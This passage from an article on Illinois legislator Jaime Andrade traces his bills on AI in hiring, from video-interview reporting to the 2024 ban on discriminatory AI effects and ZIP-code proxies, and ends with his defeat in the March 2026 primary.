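Andrade first proposed the count in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4977* (2020), filed on 18 February 2020, seven weeks after the Video Interview Act took effect. That bill did not become law. He refiled the proposal as House Bill 53 on 14 January 2021, and John Connor, a Democrat from Lockport, sponsored it in the Senate. According to the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus, Connor argued that people would not tolerate racial bias from a human interviewer and should not accept it from software. Flowers had raised much the same concern in 2019.

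The Senate passed the bill with 43 votes, 15 fewer than the 2019 act had received, and it became law on 9 July 2021, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047* (2021). The new duties began on 1 January 2022.

The amendment covers an employer that "relies solely upon" AI analysis of a video interview to decide who gets an in-person interview. The employer must record the race and ethnicity of applicants who get an in-person interview, those who do not, and those it hires. By 31 December each year, it must send the figures for the 12 months to 30 November to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, the state's business development agency. The department must then report to the governor and the legislature by 1 July on whether the data show racial bias. Employers do not have to report applicants' sex, age or disability.

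The word "solely" leaves most of the difficult cases in doubt. Suppose software scores 1,000 videos, and a recruiter looks at the top 100 and invites 20 people to an interview. A person chose those 20, but no person considered the 900 applicants with lower scores. The law does not specify whether the employer relied "solely" on AI to reject those 900, and an employer that would rather not report can easily argue that it did not, because a person made the decision. The argument is stronger if the employer also weighs résumés or a written test.

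This wording was already in the 2020 bill and in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0053* (2021) as Andrade filed it, so it was not forced on him late in the process. He may have chosen it to avoid opposition from business, or to single out cases like the hotel he had described in 2019, where software rejected 28,000 people by itself. Connor's press release left out "solely" and described the bill more broadly, as covering companies that "rely on AI screenings."

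### Evidence of compliance

The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity received no data from employers in the first three years, so it had nothing to analyze for racial bias. Its director, Richards (2023), reported this for the year to 30 November 2022, and she told the governor and the Illinois General Assembly the same about the following year. The department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) gave the same result for the year after that. A further report followed in June 2026, but its catalogue entry describes only the reporting duty, not the result.

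The reports have attracted little attention. According to the Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability's *Abstracts of State Reports* (2025), the legislature's research staff received the 2023 and 2024 reports together on 16 July 2025, more than a year after the date on the first, and the two totaled two pages.

Three years without a report could mean that no employer in Illinois lets software alone decide who gets an interview. TechTarget's account lends this some support, saying that employers using these systems keep people in the process. It could also mean that employers read "solely" narrowly, have never heard of the duty or ignore it because the Act sets no penalty. The department's reports do not show which explanation is correct. The narrow wording probably explains much of the lack of reports, but it seems unlikely that every employer in the state knows about the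 rule and has checked that it is exempt.

There is even less evidence about the original duties of notice and consent, because employers do not have to report on them. No enforcement action under the Act appears to be on public record, and no study seems to have measured how many employers give the notice or how many applicants refuse. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Current Regulations on AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the duties as current law, but this does not show that employers follow them. Andrade still lists House Bill 53 first on his website's *Key Legislation* page.

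## Laws on AI discrimination and the loss of his seat, 2021 to 2026

### House Bill 1811 and the ZIP code problem

The Video Interview Act made employers tell applicants about AI. Andrade also wanted to limit what the software could do with applicants' personal data, and in 2019 he filed House Bill 2991. It covered predictive data analytics, or software that uses personal data to forecast how someone will behave, for example as an employee or a borrower. The bill would have barred companies that judged job or credit applicants with such software from using information in it that correlated with an applicant's race or ZIP code. It expired on 13 January 2021, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2991*. Five weeks later Andrade filed it again, in nearly the same words, as House Bill 1811.

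Racial discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal, as Andrade's staff acknowledged in a press release, *Andrade Bill Fighting Racial Bias in Predictive Data Analytics Passes House*. They were concerned about proxies, neutral-looking facts that stand in for a protected trait such as race. As examples, the release listed the restaurants and neighborhoods a person visits, the websites they read and the music they like.

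A ZIP code is an especially good proxy for race in a city as segregated as Chicago. Suppose a company receives 500 applications from each of two ZIP codes. In the first, 400 of the applicants are Black, and in the second, 50 are. The company's software has no data on race, but most of the current staff live in the second ZIP code, so the software learns to favor it. It selects 10 percent of applicants from the first ZIP code and 40 percent from the second. Within each ZIP code, it selects Black applicants and others at the same rate. Overall, it selects 60 of the 450 Black applicants (13 percent) and 190 of the 550 others (35 percent). Deleting the ZIP code might not help much, since data on where people shop or went to school carry some of the same information.

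The Illinois General Assembly's *HB1811* (2021) dealt with this by banning any information that correlated with race or ZIP code. That was too broad to be practical, because income correlates with race and a lender can hardly assess a loan without knowing the applicant's income. Andrade's final version of the credit section applied only to information that "assigns specific risk factors" to race or ZIP code and led to a rejection or another adverse decision. Companies that scored more than 50 Illinois consumers a year would have needed procedures to keep such information out. This was more workable, but it arguably didn't cover subtler proxies, since a program that lowers a borrower's score because of where she shops has not assigned a risk to her ZIP code.

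Mary Flowers, who had criticized Andrade's interview bill in 2019, became a chief co-sponsor of House Bill 1811 in April 2021. Keith Wheeler, one of the Republicans who had questioned the interview bill, also became a chief co-sponsor in March 2022. The House passed House Bill 1811 by 104 to 0 on 4 March 2022. In the Senate, Bill Cunningham became chief sponsor, but the Assignments Committee never sent the bill to a standing committee, and it expired on 10 January 2023, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 1811*.

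### House Bill 3773

Andrade filed the proposal a third time on 17 February 2023, as House Bill 3773. It missed a committee deadline in March and did not move again until January 2024.

In the same term he worked with Abdelnasser Rashid, a Democrat from Bridgeview, on House Bill 3563. The bill set up a task force of people from government and business to recommend policies on AI, including how to protect consumers' information and how schools should use the technology. Rashid became a co-chair, according to *Andrade, Rashid Pass Bill Cracking Down on AI-Based Discrimination*, from Andrade's office.

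House Bill 3773 passed the House on 19 April 2024 by 106 to 0, with one member voting present. It met more resistance in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee approved it by 6 to 3. The chief Senate sponsor, Javier Cervantes, then replaced the text with an amendment that changed the kind of rule the bill imposed and the companies it covered.

| Subject | House Bill 1811 as filed, 2021 | House Bill 3773 in the House, April 2024 | Final law |
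|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Predictive data analytics | Predictive data analytics | Artificial intelligence, including generative AI |
| Hiring | No information that correlates with race or ZIP code | No rejecting applicants over biographical information such as race or ZIP code | No AI with a discriminatory effect on any protected class, and no ZIP codes as proxies |
| Credit | No information that correlates with race or ZIP code | No adverse decisions from risk factors assigned to race or ZIP code | Nothing |
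| Notice | None | None | Required |

The committee approved the new version 9 to 0, and the Senate passed it 57 to 0 on 15 May. Andrade moved the same day for the House to accept it. The House concurred on 24 May by 100 to 15, although nobody had voted against the bill in the earlier House vote. The official history does not record the opponents' reasons, but the broader duties on employers are the most likely explanation. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on 9 August as Public Act 103-0804, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*.

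Andrade was the bill's chief sponsor throughout. Rashid joined as a chief co-sponsor on 16 May, after the Senate had settled the wording, but the press release credited both men with passing it.

### What employers must do

Earlier versions restricted the data that went into the software, but the final law restricts its results. An employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination," according to the copy of *Illinois Public Act 103-0804* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The rule covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline and dismissal. The company in the ZIP code example could not defend itself simply by showing that it had deleted the ZIP codes or had meant no harm, and an applicant could point to the gap between 13 and 35 percent. However, the law does not define how large a gap counts as discrimination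 or when an employer may justify one.

Besides race, the protected classes include sex, age, disability, religion, pregnancy and military status, according to Byte Back's *Illinois passes bill to regulate use of artificial intelligence in employment settings* (2024).

Employers must also give notice when they use AI for any of these decisions. This requirement is much broader than the 2019 law, which applies only to video interviews. A manager who asks a chatbot to rank résumés or draft a list of people to dismiss would probably have to tell the people affected. But the new law does not require their consent, and it leaves the Illinois Department of Human Rights to set rules on when and how employers must give notice.

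It is unclear whether ordinary job applicants must get the notice. The law requires notice to an "employee," which the Human Rights Act defines as someone working for pay, an apprentice or an applicant for an apprenticeship. A court would probably include job applicants anyway, since a rule on recruitment and hiring would make little sense otherwise, but an employer could argue that the definition excludes them.

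Unlike the 2019 law, this one has an agency to enforce it, since the department can take complaints of civil rights violations. Getting evidence is the harder problem, because rejected applicants don't know how other applicants fared, and the law does not require employers to audit their software or publish results. House Bill 53, Andrade's 2021 reporting law, was meant to supply such figures but yielded none in its first three years.

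Employers could fairly object that they are now responsible for software they did not write and may not be able to inspect. The law covers even businesses with a single employee, and the new rule does not mention software vendors. The best reply is that an employer can track whom a program rejects without knowing how it works. This is useful for an airline with thousands of applicants, but a shop that hires two people a year will learn almost nothing from its own numbers.

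The law also took effect amid federal opposition to state AI laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force under the attorney general to challenge such laws, the news service The Center Square reported. If a challenge to the Illinois law's AI provisions succeeded, the Human Rights Act's general ban on discrimination by employers would remain. Applicants would mainly lose the right to be notified when employers use AI and the explicit rule on AI's discriminatory effects.

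### The claim about loans and credit

Andrade's press releases overstated what the law does. In May 2024 his office announced that the neighborhoods people live in, the websites they visit and their taste in music "would be banned from use in employment or credit applications." In August the Illinois House Democrats opened a release by promising that families applying for loans or credit would be "better protected from high-tech discrimination."

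The enacted AI rule applies only to employers, so it gave borrowers no new protection. The Senate had removed the credit provisions nine days before the final House vote, and Andrade himself asked the House to accept the change. Borrowers kept the protection they had under the Human Rights Act, which, as Byte Back pointed out, already banned discrimination in access to credit.

The releases were wrong about hiring too. The law does not ban any particular kind of data except ZIP codes used as proxies, so an employer may consider an applicant's music as long as the result does not discriminate. Both releases also said the law would protect "low-credit individuals," who are not a protected class.

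The error most likely came from careless reuse of the 2022 release on House Bill 1811, which has a very similar list of websites, neighborhoods and music. That bill did cover credit when the House passed it, but the August release came almost three months after the Senate amendment, which was plenty of time to correct the text.

### His views on AI, and the bills of 2025 and 2026

The same releases are the main record of what Andrade has said about AI since 2021, though staff probably helped write them. In 2022 he said House Bill 1811 set boundaries while giving the state's technology industry "room to grow." In May 2024 he warned that AI "could easily circumvent well-meaning and effective anti-discrimination measures." In his fullest statement, that August, he said AI had "limitless potential" to improve health, keep people safe and solve hard national problems, but that this should not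 outweigh people's concerns. He argued that AI must not put a better future out of reach for struggling families, "willingly or otherwise," a phrase that fits a law that judges employers by results instead of intentions.

These are the views of someone who likes the technology and worries about who gets turned down for a job or a loan. They do not address the dangers that dominated the legislature's AI debates in 2026, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or accidents involving the most powerful models.

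By then his own bills had shifted to other subjects. In December 2025 the Illinois General Assembly listed 18 House bills of the current term with Andrade as chief sponsor. Half concerned vehicles or roads, which matched his role as chair of the transportation committee, and none had AI or chatbots in its short title. His main privacy bill, House Bill 3163 on reproductive health information, went back to the Rules Committee in April 2025. Although colleagues wrote the prominent technology bills, the same listing shows Andrade chairing the technology committee's subcommittees on artificial intelligence, social media, and data privacy.

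Four of those bills had a House hearing in 2026. Daniel Didech's House Bill 4705 covered child safety rules for chatbots, whistleblower protection, and independent audits of AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, supported it. House Bill 5044 would let people harmed by chatbots sue the companies that run them. The other two dealt with AI forgeries in political campaigns and with prices that sellers set using a customer's personal data. The Center Square's account of the hearing did not mention Andrade.

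Pritzker signed the year's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It made Illinois the first state to require outside audits of the largest developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The House passed it unanimously, so Andrade did not vote against it, but nothing in the coverage suggests that he did more than vote.

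### The primary of 17 March 2026

Andrade's challenger was Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, who was born in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and runs the Latino Union of Chicago, an organization of day laborers and domestic workers. He told Ballotpedia that his first bill would set up centers to connect workers of any immigration status with responsible employers. He also wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and public funding for election campaigns. His supporters included the Chicago Teachers Union and Rossana Rodriguez Sanchez, the alderwoman for the 33rd Ward, Richard Mell's old base.

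The campaign was mostly about immigration. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had carried out large raids in Chicago the previous fall, and Andrade sent voters mailers that described Alvelo-Rivera as "standing with" politicians who wanted to expand ICE. Alvelo-Rivera did not support expanding it, and his supporters said he had helped organize the neighborhood response to the raids.

When asked to justify the mailers, Andrade produced a document listing a chain of connections, which Olander of the *Chicago Tribune* described in *Illinois Democrats are trying desperately to tie their opponents to ICE*. US Representative Delia Ramirez supported Alvelo-Rivera, and she had taken campaign contributions from two California Democrats who voted in 2024 for a measure that raised funding for parts of ICE. But Ramirez herself had voted against the measure and wanted to abolish the agency, so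 these connections were not evidence of her views on ICE, let alone Alvelo-Rivera's. She called the mailers "vicious lies." Andrade went further in an online advertisement, claiming that "insiders who funded Trump's ICE raids" were also funding his opponent. In *Shenanigans!*, Miller (2026), who had seen similar attacks in other races, thought this one was perhaps the most blatant.

33rd Ward Working Families, a progressive group in the district that backed Alvelo-Rivera, criticized Andrade in *33WF Calls On Our Community to Elect a New State Rep* for taking thousands of dollars from the Illinois Policy Institute, a conservative think tank hostile to the teachers' union. Its *2026 primary endorsements* called Alvelo-Rivera the only candidate refusing money from corporations and billionaires. Alvelo-Rivera did accept union money, including $30,000 from the Illinois Federation of Teachers,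 which had endorsed Andrade in 2016, and more than $72,000 from the Chicago Teachers Union's political committee in February.

Andrade had over $2 million in support, including his own fundraising and more than $840,000 from outside groups, compared with about $268,000 for Alvelo-Rivera, according to Miller (2026) in *Money can't buy me love*. The outside groups' backers included the betting company DraftKings and Meta, which owns Facebook.

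Meta's money was part of a $65 million effort to elect state politicians friendly to AI, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Andrade was an odd choice because he had sponsored some of the state's main restrictions on AI. Meta may have valued his moderate tone and his subcommittee posts, or expected an incumbent to win. The company's group, Making Our Tomorrow, spent about $750,000 on four Illinois legislative races and won one, according to IPM News' *Super PAC scorecard*. There is little sign that AI itself mattered to voters in the 40th District, where the reported arguments were about ICE and donors.

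Alvelo-Rivera won by 9,213 votes (55.98 percent) to 7,246 (44.02 percent) in the unofficial count that the Chicago Board of Elections published on 31 March. By Miller's totals, Andrade's side had spent or raised nearly $300 per vote he received, compared with about $29 for Alvelo-Rivera.

Miller credited the result to Alvelo-Rivera's many volunteers, a well-run campaign and a message that used Andrade's false attack. The mailers seem to have backfired. They led Ramirez and three local officials to hold a press conference denouncing Andrade, and they accused an immigrant rights organizer, whose work many people in the district knew, of siding with ICE. Outside money alone is a weaker explanation, because the same DraftKings-backed group also supported two other Chicago incumbents, Kam Buckner and Aaron Ortiz, who won their primaries easily.

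The victory made Alvelo-Rivera the Democratic nominee in the November election for a safely Democratic district. Andrade does not appear to have announced what he will do after his term ends in January.
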